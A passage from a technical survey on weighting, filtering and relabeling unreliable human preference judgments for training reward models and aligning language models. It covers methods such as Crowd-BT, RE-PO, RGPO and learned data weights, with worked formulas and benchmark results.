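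The filter removes the more permissive raters, and their permissiveness may be a considered view. It doesn't seem to remove a recognizable social group, because demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted a rater's ratio. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, such traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in the harm ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits, so disagreements about harm need not follow them.

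Some of the flips may also be due to chance. PluriHarms was built to include many borderline prompts, whose verdicts can change with a few votes. Drawing raters from a random half of the pool would have shown how many flips to expect from chance alone, but none of the three pools was a random half. The experiment shows that the verdict on roughly one prompt in nine depends on whether the less consistent half of the raters is included. It doesn't show that these raters were wrong, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model.

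### The case for preserving disagreement

Some researchers prefer not to look for a single answer to such questions. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) cite Aroyo and Welty's 2015 article "Truth Is a Lie", among others, for the view that several answers to an item may be equally valid. On this view, combining votes into one label discards information about the people the system will affect.

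In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that a developer who can't satisfy everyone should at least choose openly whose views count. Their system learns to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, and the system repeatedly fills the seats with matching raters and combines their predicted votes. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for detecting toxic comments, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's default juries would have had.

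When reliability estimates change, the developer can change the jury without altering the stored votes or claiming that the people who lose seats have become less accurate. However, the jury's votes are only predictions. They missed individual raters' scores by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same score for every rater.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that preserving disagreement makes sense only if the answers express preferences. Giving a jury seat to the person who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 adds noise to the verdict without representing anyone's view. They don't reject pluralistic methods, but they want developers to check first that raters hold stable views to represent.

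Experiments with NUTMEG partly support both sides. On real politeness ratings, models trained on its separate labels for each group predicted each group's answers better than models trained on single combined labels. They also did better than models trained on every raw vote, so removing noise helped even when the goal was to preserve disagreement. On offensiveness ratings, the approaches did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues suspect that people disagreed there for reasons unrelated to age, race, gender or education, such as different views on whether friendly swearing is offensive.

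### Self-consistency against agreement with others

For questions of value, self-consistency is a fairer test than agreement with others, because it compares raters with themselves and so doesn't penalize them for being in a minority. The careful 20 would score 100%, while a rater who makes independent mistakes on 30% of the items would score 58%.

Raters' self-consistency scores may be too similar to tell the raters apart. Abercrombie and colleagues asked 16 people to repeat 200 judgments after two weeks, using items that earlier raters had disagreed about. The 16 people repeated their own answers 74.2% of the time, while two different people agreed 66.7% of the time. Individual self-consistency ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 items per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about three points.

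Abercrombie and colleagues also proposed using both tests together. If raters disagree with each other but give the same answers when asked again, the item is probably subjective. If they also change their own answers, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. Their experiment didn't confirm this, though the idea is plausible. Two researchers labeled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and these labels had no significant relationship to either kind of agreement. The two researchers often disagreed with each other, so the problem may have been the labels.

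*ARTICLE* (Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues, 2024) tests a rater's consistency without repeating questions. A language model is shown ten of the rater's judgments about offensive comments and predicts the others. If the predictions are poor, the rater is treated as inconsistent. This method flags quite different people from CrowdTruth, which scores raters by their agreement with others. In one dataset, when each method flagged the lower-scoring half of raters, only 16–20% of those flagged by either method were flagged by both.

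After Dutta and colleagues removed the unpredictable raters, a model predicted the views of Democrats, Republicans and independents more accurately than after filtering with CrowdTruth. The comparison is biased toward their method, because the same language model selected the raters and then predicted the group labels. The method also risks a new bias against minorities, because a rater with a coherent but unusual outlook may be hard for the model to predict. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reliably distinguish justified disagreement from inconsistency.

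Consistency can also be a sign that no person did the work. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes, labeled each episode's role in the story, and repeated the task weeks or months later. The expert's two sets of labels agreed at only 0.17 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three families of AI models agreed with themselves at 0.50 to 0.85. The comparison is uneven, since the models repeated the task almost immediately and there was only one human reader. Even so, a developer who gives more weight to consistent raters may favor those who paste in a chatbot's answers.

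Self-consistency also can't separate the chemistry novice, the rater who judges rudeness and the permissive rater, because all three may repeat their answers perfectly. To tell them apart, a developer has to learn their reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for natural language inference. Raters explained their labels, then judged whether their own and their colleagues' explanations were valid. Agreement was 0.35 at first, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.50 after raters withdrew labels they no longer found valid, and to 0.69 after colleagues had reviewed them too. Much of what looked like legitimate variation was therefore error, at least by the raters' own later judgment.

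Having annotators review their own reasons is fairer than having colleagues review them, but it misses a lot. Weber-Genzel et al. found that, of the 153 rejected labels marking a sentence as neither following from another nor contradicting it, 92 were rejected only by the annotator's colleagues. Colleagues are probably right to reject a bad explanation when the question is about language, but when it is about values, they may reject a good explanation because they don't share the view behind it, and the careful minority would be outvoted again.

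## Reweighting stored comparisons during training

A developer can reweight votes when combining them, but many preference comparisons have only one vote. The developer can still change how much such a comparison affects the model by building the rater's reliability into the training loss. The model's prediction then serves as a second vote, because the model has learned from thousands of other comparisons which responses people tend to prefer.

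Most of these methods assume one true preference per pair, as Dawid-Skene does, so a careful minority would lose influence here too.

### A Bradley-Terry model for unreliable raters

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. Their version, Crowd-BT, gives the probability that a rater records a preference for item i over item j as:

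P(rater records i over j) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

Here p is the Bradley-Terry probability that i is better, and η is the rater's reliability. The first term covers the case where i is better and the rater gets it right, and the second covers the case where j is better and the rater gets it wrong. Crowd-BT fits the scores and the reliabilities together by maximizing the likelihood.

For a perfect rater, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. As in Dawid-Skene, judgments from a rater who guesses at random have no effect, and those from a rater who is usually wrong count as evidence for the opposite choice.

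The formula also limits how much a single wrong label can add to the loss. In the study-advice example from Wang and colleagues, the reward models gave the rater's odd choice a probability of about 0.3%, for a loss of 5.86. If the rater is wrong 10% of the time, Crowd-BT gives the same choice a probability of about 10%, which reduces the loss to 2.28. The loss can't exceed −log 0.1, or 2.30, however large the score difference.

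Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 491 documents with known reading levels. They showed pairs of passages to 624 people, asked which was harder to read, and collected 12,728 answers. With each method at its best setting, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for ordinary Bradley-Terry and 67.0% for Bradley-Terry applied to majority votes. The gain was probably small because most of the raters were good, and the model estimated that about half were perfect.

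Gains were larger when the simulated raters varied more. When their average reliability was 67%, accuracy rose from 80% to 87%. When it was 33%, Crowd-BT put only 11% of pairs in the right order, because it initially assumed that every rater was perfect and settled on a nearly reversed ranking. Dawid-Skene can also settle on a reversed solution. Starting Crowd-BT from each rater's score on five comparisons with known answers raised accuracy to 90%. Five answers are far too few to measure a rater's reliability precisely, but they were enough to keep the model from settling on the reversed ranking.

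Crowd-BT learns a separate score for every document, so it needs documents that appear in several comparisons. A chatbot response may appear in only one. To use the formula on such responses, a developer needs scores from a model that computes them from the text.

### How RE-PO weights one comparison

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to language models. With DPO, p is the probability of the recorded preference under the policy's implied scores. RE-PO repeats three calculations during training.

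It first computes the probability w that the recorded label is correct:

w = ηp / [ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)]

This is the E-step of Dawid-Skene for a single vote, with the model's probability p in place of the prior. In log-odds, the rater's usual weight is simply added to the model's opinion:

log[w/(1−w)] = log[p/(1−p)] + log[η/(1−η)]

Next, RE-PO trains the policy on both possible labels, in proportion to their probabilities:

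loss = −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

Finally, it updates the rater's reliability. The exact version sets reliability to the average of w over all of that rater's comparisons. Because training handles a small batch at a time, the practical version moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the average for the current batch.

For example, a model might give the recorded preference a probability of 0.2 when the rater's estimated reliability is 0.9. The two products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so w = 0.18/0.26, or 0.69. The label is still more likely right than wrong, despite the low probability the model assigns it. If the developer lowers the reliability estimate to 0.6, the products become 0.12 and 0.32, and w falls to 0.27, which means the label is probably wrong.

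To see how the reliability estimate updates, suppose the batch contains one other comparison from this rater, and the model assigns its label a probability of p = 0.8. At a reliability of 0.9, that label has a w of 0.97. The rater's average w for the batch is 0.83, so the estimate moves from 0.900 to 0.893. It would take many such batches to change the estimate much.

RE-PO in effect measures raters by their agreement with the model, so it can estimate reliability even when every pair has only one vote, which the votes alone don't permit. But at the start of DPO training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so every p is one half and every w equals η. RE-PO can tell raters apart only after the model has learned some preferences, and if those preferences are bad, it would underestimate the reliability of good raters. Cao and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true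 reliabilities if the model's probabilities are already perfectly calibrated, a condition no real model meets. In a test with artificially flipped labels, the estimates still stayed close to the true values, which the researchers had defined by GPT-4o's answers.

### Weakening a label or reversing it

A simpler way to use a reliability estimate is to multiply a comparison's loss by it. In ordinary training, a comparison corrects the score difference by 1 − p, so a multiplier of 0.6 makes the correction 0.6 × (1 − p). The correction is never negative, so a small multiplier reduces the effect of a bad label, but training still moves the model toward that label.

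With RE-PO, the correction is w − p. The table gives both corrections for the comparison above, where p = 0.2. A positive correction favors the response the rater preferred.

| Reliability | w | Correction, loss × reliability | Correction, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.69 | +0.72 | +0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | +0.48 | +0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | +0.24 | −0.10 |

RE-PO reverses the direction of training only for raters who are wrong more often than they are right, so Cao and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that a w near zero flips it. Suppose a rater's reliability is 0.6 and the model gives the opposite preference a probability of 80%. RE-PO then puts 73% of the weight on the opposite preference. Because this is less than 80%, training still nudges the model slightly toward the recorded label. This makes sense, because a judgment from someone who is right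 60% of the time is weak evidence for the label they chose.

RE-PO has a bigger effect on labels that the model strongly contradicts. For the study-advice comparison, ordinary training produces a correction of 0.997. Multiplying the loss by 0.9 reduces this to 0.90, while RE-PO reduces it to 0.02. If the label is a mistake, RE-PO removes almost all the harm. But if the rater noticed something that the model has consistently missed, the model will learn almost nothing from the label.

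A developer who wants a revised reliability estimate to reverse labels from a rater with a reliability of 0.6 can store w and train a new model on it. The new model starts at p = 0.5. The old reliability gives w = 0.69 and a first correction of +0.19. The revised reliability gives w = 0.27 and a correction of −0.23, so training now favors the response the rater rejected. Rounding 0.27 down to 0, a plain reversed label, would make the correction −0.50, which treats a 73% probability as certainty.

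### RE-PO's results

The main experiments compared RE-PO with ordinary training for DPO and for three related methods with different losses, IPO, SimPO and CPO. They also included label smoothing, which assumes the same small chance of error for every label. The scores are from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

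| Method | Model | Ordinary | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% |
| IPO | Mistral-7B | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% |
| SimPO | Mistral-7B | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% |
| CPO | Mistral-7B | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% |
| DPO | Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| IPO | Llama-3-8B | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | Llama-3-8B | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| CPO | Llama-3-8B | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

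RE-PO beat ordinary training in all eight cases, by an average of 3.4 points, and beat label smoothing in six. Since the benchmark has only 805 prompts, chance could explain the smallest gains.

These gains didn't come from telling raters apart, because the datasets didn't record who made each judgment. Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as one rater's, on the grounds that a pool of raters has an average reliability. But averaging a careful rater (0.9) with a guesser (0.5) gives 0.7, and at p = 0.2 both raters' labels then have a w of 0.37. With separate estimates, the careful rater's label would have a w of 0.69, and the guesser's would have 0.20, which is equal to p and so produces no correction.

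The better test for a reliability revision used MultiPref, a collection of preference comparisons from 227 identified raters. There, RE-PO raised the win rate of DPO from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral-7B. The gains were similar with a different AI judge. But the experiment doesn't establish whether knowing who the raters were helped, because it compared RE-PO only with plain DPO, not with a version that gave all 227 raters the same reliability. The gains of 4.4 and 3.0 points are also no larger overall than the 3.3 and 7.0 points RE-PO achieved on the other data with a single imaginary rater.

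The method is also sensitive to the initial reliability value. On Mistral-7B, changing only this value from 0.9 to 0.99 lowered the win rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. At 0.99, the label in the worked example has a w of 0.96, so the model mostly learns mistakes as if they were correct. Starting at 0.55 gave 31.4%, with first corrections of only 0.05, an eighth of what they are at 0.9. The final models differed even though the updates should, in principle, repair a bad starting value. The main experiments used the best of these settings, so a developer who can't try several should expect less than the 7-point gain.

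Without rater identities, RE-PO relies heavily on the model's own disagreement with a label, which can reinforce the model's mistakes. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tried to reduce this risk with two reward models. In each batch, each model picks the comparisons on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains only on those. The second model doesn't need to be more accurate to help, as long as it makes different mistakes. After the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in Anthropic's data, an ordinary reward model scored 64.4% on RewardBench, a test of reward models. A single model that filtered its own data scored 67.6%, and the pair scored 74.4%.

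### RGPO, which combines the votes first

If several people judged each pair, the developer can check the raters against each other instead of relying on the model. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) propose RGPO, which runs Dawid-Skene before training. RGPO takes the most probable answer (the first response, the second response or a tie) as the derived label and drops the pairs labeled as ties.

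RGPO then gives each remaining pair a weight based on how much its raters agreed. A rater's reliability score is the average of the three correct-answer entries in their confusion matrix. Leaving out tie votes, P is the share of the total reliability that belongs to raters who chose the first response. The weight is:

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ [1 + tanh(s/λ)]

The agreement score s is 1 when the raters are unanimous and 0 when they are evenly split. The function tanh rises from 0 at s = 0 toward 1, and the default λ is 1. For four equally reliable raters, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one vote 0.59 and an even split 0.50. A unanimous pair therefore counts 1.76 times as much as an evenly split one, which is the largest ratio possible at the default λ. The formula never gives a weight below 0.50, so it can't remove a pair from training or reverse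 it.

Using s itself as the weight scored 35.54% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B and MultiPref, practically the same as plain DPO, even though it changes the weights more and gives an even split zero weight. This is probably because it also cuts the weight of a three-to-one vote to 0.19, although such votes are usually informative.

The next table separates the two steps for the same model and data. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests.

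| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with equal votes | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.77% | 42.5% |
| Dawid-Skene labels only | 37.48% | 45.4% |
| Both (RGPO) | 38.30% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the new labels. In particular, Dawid-Skene classified 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every vote counted equally, so RGPO trains on about a fifth fewer pairs. Simply dropping the judgments that raters had marked as unsure or random raised the score only to 36.08%.

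The weights add less than a point, and that gain may be due to chance. When Huang and colleagues raised λ from 2.5 to 3, the highest possible weight fell only from 0.69 to 0.66, yet the win rate rose from 36.4% to 39.1%. That difference is about as large as RGPO's entire gain over DPO. If such a small change in the weights can move the score this much, single training runs can't establish which formula is best.

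Across two models, two datasets and three training methods, RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate in all 12 combinations, by between 0.1 and 11.7 points. The largest gain was on HelpSteer2, in a case where ordinary SimPO had left the model worse than before training. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the first-listed rating of every item as one rater's, the second as another's, and so on. The estimated "reliabilities" may therefore describe positions in the file rather than individual raters.

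RGPO and RE-PO also produce very different reliability estimates for the same 227 MultiPref raters. RGPO's estimates average 0.65, while most of RE-PO's are close to 1. RGPO allows three possible answers and compares raters with each other, whereas RE-PO allows two, starts from a high value and compares raters with the model. A developer therefore shouldn't carry a reliability estimate over from one method to the other.

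### Learning the weights from trusted comparisons

A developer can also choose weights without estimating anyone's reliability. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, start from a small set of trusted comparisons and look for the weights that make a reward model do well on it. Every stored comparison begins with a weight of 1. The method trains the reward model for a stretch, then calculates how its loss on the trusted set would have changed if each stored comparison had counted slightly more. It adjusts each weight accordingly:

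new weight = max(0, old weight − step size × change in trusted loss per unit of weight)

Over several training runs, the method repeatedly lowers the weight of comparisons that make the model worse on the trusted set and raises the weight of those that make it better. Calculating the effect of a long stretch of training takes a lot of computation, but Driss and colleagues found that looking only one or a few steps ahead worked much worse. The weights can't go below zero, so the method can remove a wrong label but can't reverse it.

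The researchers applied it to 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the trusted set, they used 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding that came from qualified raters or had checkable answers, and they tested the result on another 6,796. The learned weights reduced the test loss from the unweighted model's 0.663 to 0.557. A model that gives every preference a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned little useful for these questions.

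When the researchers added 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or manipulators, the method lowered the weights of those comparisons and restored the lost performance in almost every mixture. In another test, they combined 45,000 human judgments with 110,000 from the AI model Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with the original users 68% of the time. The mixture did worse than the human judgments alone when all judgments were weighted equally, but better than either source alone when the weights were learned.

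However, these weights measure how useful a judgment is for a particular goal, which isn't the same as how reliable it is. An accurate judgment about two poems may get a low weight if the trusted set is about chemistry. The goal also affects the results when the data stay the same. Driss and colleagues found that weights chosen to help the reward model rank chatbots correctly raised the correlation with the true ranking from 0.54 to 0.63, while weights chosen to predict individual comparisons raised it only to 0.57. A low weight therefore doesn't show that the rater was careless, and it isn't a good reason to dismiss anyone.

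The trusted set can be small. For every number of trusted comparisons the researchers tried, using 250 of them to choose the weights and adding the rest to the training data worked best. But repeated adjustments can overfit the trusted set. In one experiment with expert-level questions, the first few adjustments improved the test loss and later ones worsened it, so the developer needs separate trusted data to decide when to stop.

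Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved models of up to 7 billion. Another version predicts each weight from the text of the prompt and the two responses, so it can weight comparisons that arrive later. After learning from 45,000 comparisons in the Arena collection, it worked on the full collection. It has no information about raters, though, so its weights would not change if a developer found out that someone was guessing. A developer could add the rater's identity as an input, but Driss and colleagues didn't test this.

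### When weights lose their effect

Multiplying the loss by a weight may stop having an effect if training goes on long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights shifted the networks' labels toward the animal with more weight. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights no longer had a clear effect on how many pictures the networks labeled as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave the same answer for a test picture, slightly more than the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting values.

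When a model can't fit every example, weights influence which ones it gets wrong. A large network can fit them all, so the weights eventually have little effect. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, an example with a large score difference d has a loss of approximately e^−d. Multiplying that loss by 0.1 gives e^−(d + 2.3), so a weight of 0.1 has the same effect as adding 2.3 to the score difference. This matters when typical differences are around 3, but hardly at all when they reach 100, and they keep growing for as long as the network can fit every label.

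By the same reasoning, a network that trains for long enough will learn a wrong label at any weight above zero. Byrd and Lipton didn't test this directly, because they weighted whole categories rather than suspected errors. In one experiment they flipped 5% of the labels, and the category weights still had little lasting effect.

Removing examples had a lasting effect. Weighting them also did when training used L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameter values that stops the score differences from growing without limit. But the effect of the weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, and a developer has no obvious way to choose a penalty that gives a rater with a reliability of 0.6 the right influence. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training,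 did not.

Training on a stored probability avoids the problem. If the stored w is 0.27, the loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.27, which corresponds to a score difference of −0.98. Once the model reaches that difference, the loss doesn't push it any further. RE-PO lacks this protection because it recalculates w as the model changes. If the model gradually memorizes a wrong label from a rater who is usually right, p rises toward 1 and so does w.

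Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later supported the basic finding in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, which explains mathematically why the effect of weights fades. But according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), their results suggest that weights can still affect how well a model handles new data if training stops after a limited number of steps.

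Reward model training usually stops well before the weights' effect would fade. Driss and colleagues trained for at most one pass through the data, and the learned weights clearly improved their results. RGPO's runs took two or three passes. Byrd and Lipton needed over 100 passes before the effect of extreme weights stabilized in a language model that developers normally train for three or four. Neither Driss and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues set out to measure fading, so their results don't show how many passes are safe. A developer who plans to make many passes should remove a guesser's comparisons entirely. For raters who are merely less reliable, the developer should train on stored probabilities instead of multiplying the loss by a weight.

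## Relabeling: which judgments to collect again and from whom

Giving a guesser's comparisons zero weight stops them from doing harm, but the developer still doesn't know which response in each pair was better. If nobody else judged the pair, the developer can't find out from the stored votes. RE-PO can use the model's own prediction, but that only repeats what the model has already learned, while a new judgment adds information. If the developer sends the guesser's 5,000 pairs to new raters who are right 84% of the time, about 4,200 of the new labels will be correct, compared with 2,500 of the old ones.

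If two other raters who are each right 84% of the time had also judged every pair, only the roughly 1,350 pairs on which they disagree would need a new judgment. Where they agree, their answer is right 96.5% of the time, and one more vote from an equally good rater couldn't overturn it.

### Another judgment or a new pair

The same money could pay for judgments on pairs that nobody has seen yet. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied this choice for simple classifiers. If 2N + 1 independent raters are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability:

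q = Σ (from i = 0 to N) C(2N+1, i) × p^(2N+1−i) × (1−p)^i

Here i is the number of wrong votes, and C(2N+1, i) is the number of ways to choose which raters cast them. With p = 0.7, the majority of three raters is right 78% of the time, so two extra judgments on an old pair raise its label's reliability from 70% to 78%. The same two judgments on new pairs would give two more labels at 70%.

Whether to collect more judgments on old examples or label new ones depends on how much the model still gains from more examples. In simulations with a mushroom dataset, Sheng and colleagues found that extra judgments on the same 100 examples helped more than new examples when raters were right 60% of the time. With 50 examples and raters who were right 80% of the time, new examples helped more, because having only 50 examples limits the model's accuracy even if every label is correct.

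Collecting repeated judgments also makes more sense when new items are expensive. When an unlabeled item cost three times as much as a judgment and raters were right 60% of the time, buying five judgments per item beat buying one on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other. This reason usually doesn't apply to preference pairs, because a model can write both responses cheaply.

Lin, Mausam and Weld were more skeptical of relabeling in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (2014). They found that classifiers often do better with one noisy label on each of many items than with several labels on each of fewer items, although relabeling is sometimes very important. Relabeling tends to help more when the model is flexible, the noise is moderate and the budget is small.

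The choice between relabeling an old pair and labeling a new one is easier when the original rater was guessing, because the old label contains no information. A new judgment is effectively the first label for a pair the developer already has. The main reason to use a new pair is then that it can contain responses from the current model.

### Ranking the pairs

A developer who can't relabel everything should start where a new judgment is likely to change the label and the change would make a difference:

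priority = P(new judgment changes the label) × effect of the change

This is essentially the expected-impact rule that Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016) proposed in *Re-Active Learning*. They measure the effect by retraining the classifier with the changed label and counting how many of its predictions change.

Suppose a new rater is right 80% of the time, and the developer measures the effect on 10,000 test comparisons. The numbers in the fourth column are invented for illustration.

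| Who judged the pair | P(stored label is correct) | P(new judgment changes it) | Test answers that would change | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guesser, on a common cooking question | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.0 |
| A rater with reliability 0.60, on a rare drug question | 0.60 | 0.44 | 10 | 4.4 |
| A rater with reliability 0.75, on another drug question | 0.75 | 0.35 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Two agreeing raters with reliability 0.80, on a third drug question | 0.94 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

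In the second row, the stored label is correct with probability 0.6, and the new rater would mistakenly contradict it 20% of the time, which gives 0.12. The label is wrong with probability 0.4, and the new rater would correct it 80% of the time, which gives 0.32. The new label would therefore differ from the stored one with probability 0.44, and about 73% of those changes would be corrections. This pair comes first even though the guesser's label is more doubtful, because the guesser's label is on a cooking question and the model has many others to learn from.

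Revising a reliability estimate can reorder the whole list. While the developer still believed that the guesser was right 84% of the time, the first row's priority would have been zero, because a new rater who is right 80% of the time couldn't have changed the label.

The zero in the last row is slightly misleading, because three contrary votes can change the label, though one can't. Lin and colleagues account for this by dividing the effect of a changed label by the number of extra votes needed. Here the chance that three new raters would all contradict the label is about 4%, so the priority per vote is 20 × 0.038/3, or about 0.25, which still puts the pair last.

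In tests with real human labels, the method clearly outperformed the alternatives at recognizing sentences that state where someone was born. On galaxy pictures, its advantage could have been due to chance. Even with a small classifier, the method took over seven hours to choose 1,000 items, or 26 seconds each, about as long as a person would need to label one. It would be impractical for a reward model, which would have to be retrained twice for every candidate.

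Sheng and colleagues offer a score that takes less compute, the square root of the product of label uncertainty and model uncertainty. Label uncertainty depends on the votes, and model uncertainty depends on how close the model's prediction is to 50%. In simulations with raters who were right 60% of the time, this score raised average accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when every item received extra labels in turn. Model uncertainty alone reached 78.8%, and label uncertainty alone 76.4%.

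Label uncertainty depends on the number of votes and the raters' accuracy as well as on how evenly the votes split. With raters who are right 60% of the time, a vote of 600 to 400 leaves almost no doubt, while a unanimous vote of three is wrong 23% of the time. A program that selects items only by the split will keep collecting votes for the first item and never return to the second. A program that selects items only by the model's uncertainty can also get stuck, because another vote on an item whose label is already settled changes neither the label nor the model, so the program picks the same item again.

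### The same rater, several new ones or an expert

Asking the original rater again makes sense if the problem was temporary, such as rater 1004's mid-session lapse. It doesn't help with a rater who thinks "harmful" means "rude", unless someone explains the mistake first. Even a careful second answer shouldn't count as an independent vote, because the rater may repeat a misreading.

A majority vote among several new raters can correct individual mistakes, but it isn't always more accurate than the best rater. Sheng and colleagues considered three raters with reliabilities of p − d, p and p + d, whose majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³ + d²(2p − 1). With raters at 60%, 70% and 80%, the majority is right 78.8% of the time, so a developer who has an expert at 80% should use the expert's answer rather than an unweighted vote of the three. At p = 0.7, the majority beats the best rater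 only if d is below about nine percentage points.

Experts often disagree too, but *TASTE* suggests a way to get better answers from them. Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs, then kept only confident preferences between research proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This produced 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%. Discussion is useful for relabeling, but the filters are less useful because a developer relabeling a particular pair can't drop it for being close, as a benchmark can.

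### AI judges

AI judges are fast and cheap, but they did much worse than people on *TASTE*. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time. If we treat those labels as correct, a judge who is right 60% of the time has a vote weight of 0.41, compared with 1.21 for a researcher who is right 77% of the time. Three independent AI judges with 60% accuracy would therefore all have to agree to count as much as one researcher, and a majority vote would need about 13 of them to match one researcher's accuracy. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points, and almost all the models scored within the range that chance could explain.

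Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, but got only about four of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same prompt. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but preference comparisons always involve two responses to the same prompt. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models focus too much on how well each proposal answers the prompt. A reader of their forum post objected that neither the people nor the model had a fair chance, since people seemed to have about ten minutes per proposal and the model used very little text to reason.

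AI judges do better when one option contains a definite mistake. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) paired experiment designs from published papers with versions containing a planted flaw. Claude Opus 5, which was near chance on *TASTE*, identified the sound version 77.9% of the time. A model got credit only if it chose correctly in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

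Models were still very sensitive to the order of the two designs, and they tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific or conventional. A developer using an AI judge should therefore show the judge each pair in both orders and send the pair to a person if the answers conflict.

### Cleaning with reward models

Developers can also use existing reward models to find suspicious labels. In an early example, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked Anthropic's comparisons with eight highly ranked reward models. The human label conflicted with all eight models on 7.1% of the pairs, and with five to seven of them on another 18.7%.

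To find out why, three people reviewed 160 pairs and explained their answers. Unlike the original raters, they could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The researchers identified six sources of unreliability: plain mistakes, questions of taste, different criteria, different thresholds for the same criterion, pairs in which both responses were harmful, and pairs in which both were irrelevant or wrong.

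Their cleaning method flips the label when all eight models contradict it, on the assumption that the rater made a mistake. It removes pairs about harmlessness when only one to three models support the label, because both responses in these pairs are often bad. It keeps the rest, including disagreements about taste.

A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts, according to GPT-4o. But the case for flipping labels is weaker than it looks. In the first group, the researchers examined only labels that the new reviewers had already rejected. Plain mistakes explained 64% of these, so this percentage doesn't show how many labels in the whole group were wrong.

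A much larger effort followed in 2025. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. They first built up a set of about a million pairs over eight rounds. In each round, people carefully checked some pairs, and the researchers tested the current reward model on them. For each checked pair, they then retrieved similar unchecked ones for AI judges to label:

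number retrieved = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

The reward model gives the human answer probability p. A pair that the model gets wrong brings in eight similar pairs, while a pair with p = 0.9 brings in only one. The AI judges also saw similar pairs that people had already labeled.

The second stage used no new human labels. It usually kept a stored label if the reward model agreed with it, and otherwise let AI judges decide. The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Flipping rejected labels and adding those pairs back raised the average to 88.6.

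Checking the labels mattered more than adding data. In an earlier version of the project, 12 million additional unchecked pairs failed to improve on the initial model. Liu and colleagues also compared judges in the first round. AI judges alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labeled examples added 0.9 points. The AI judges dated from 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

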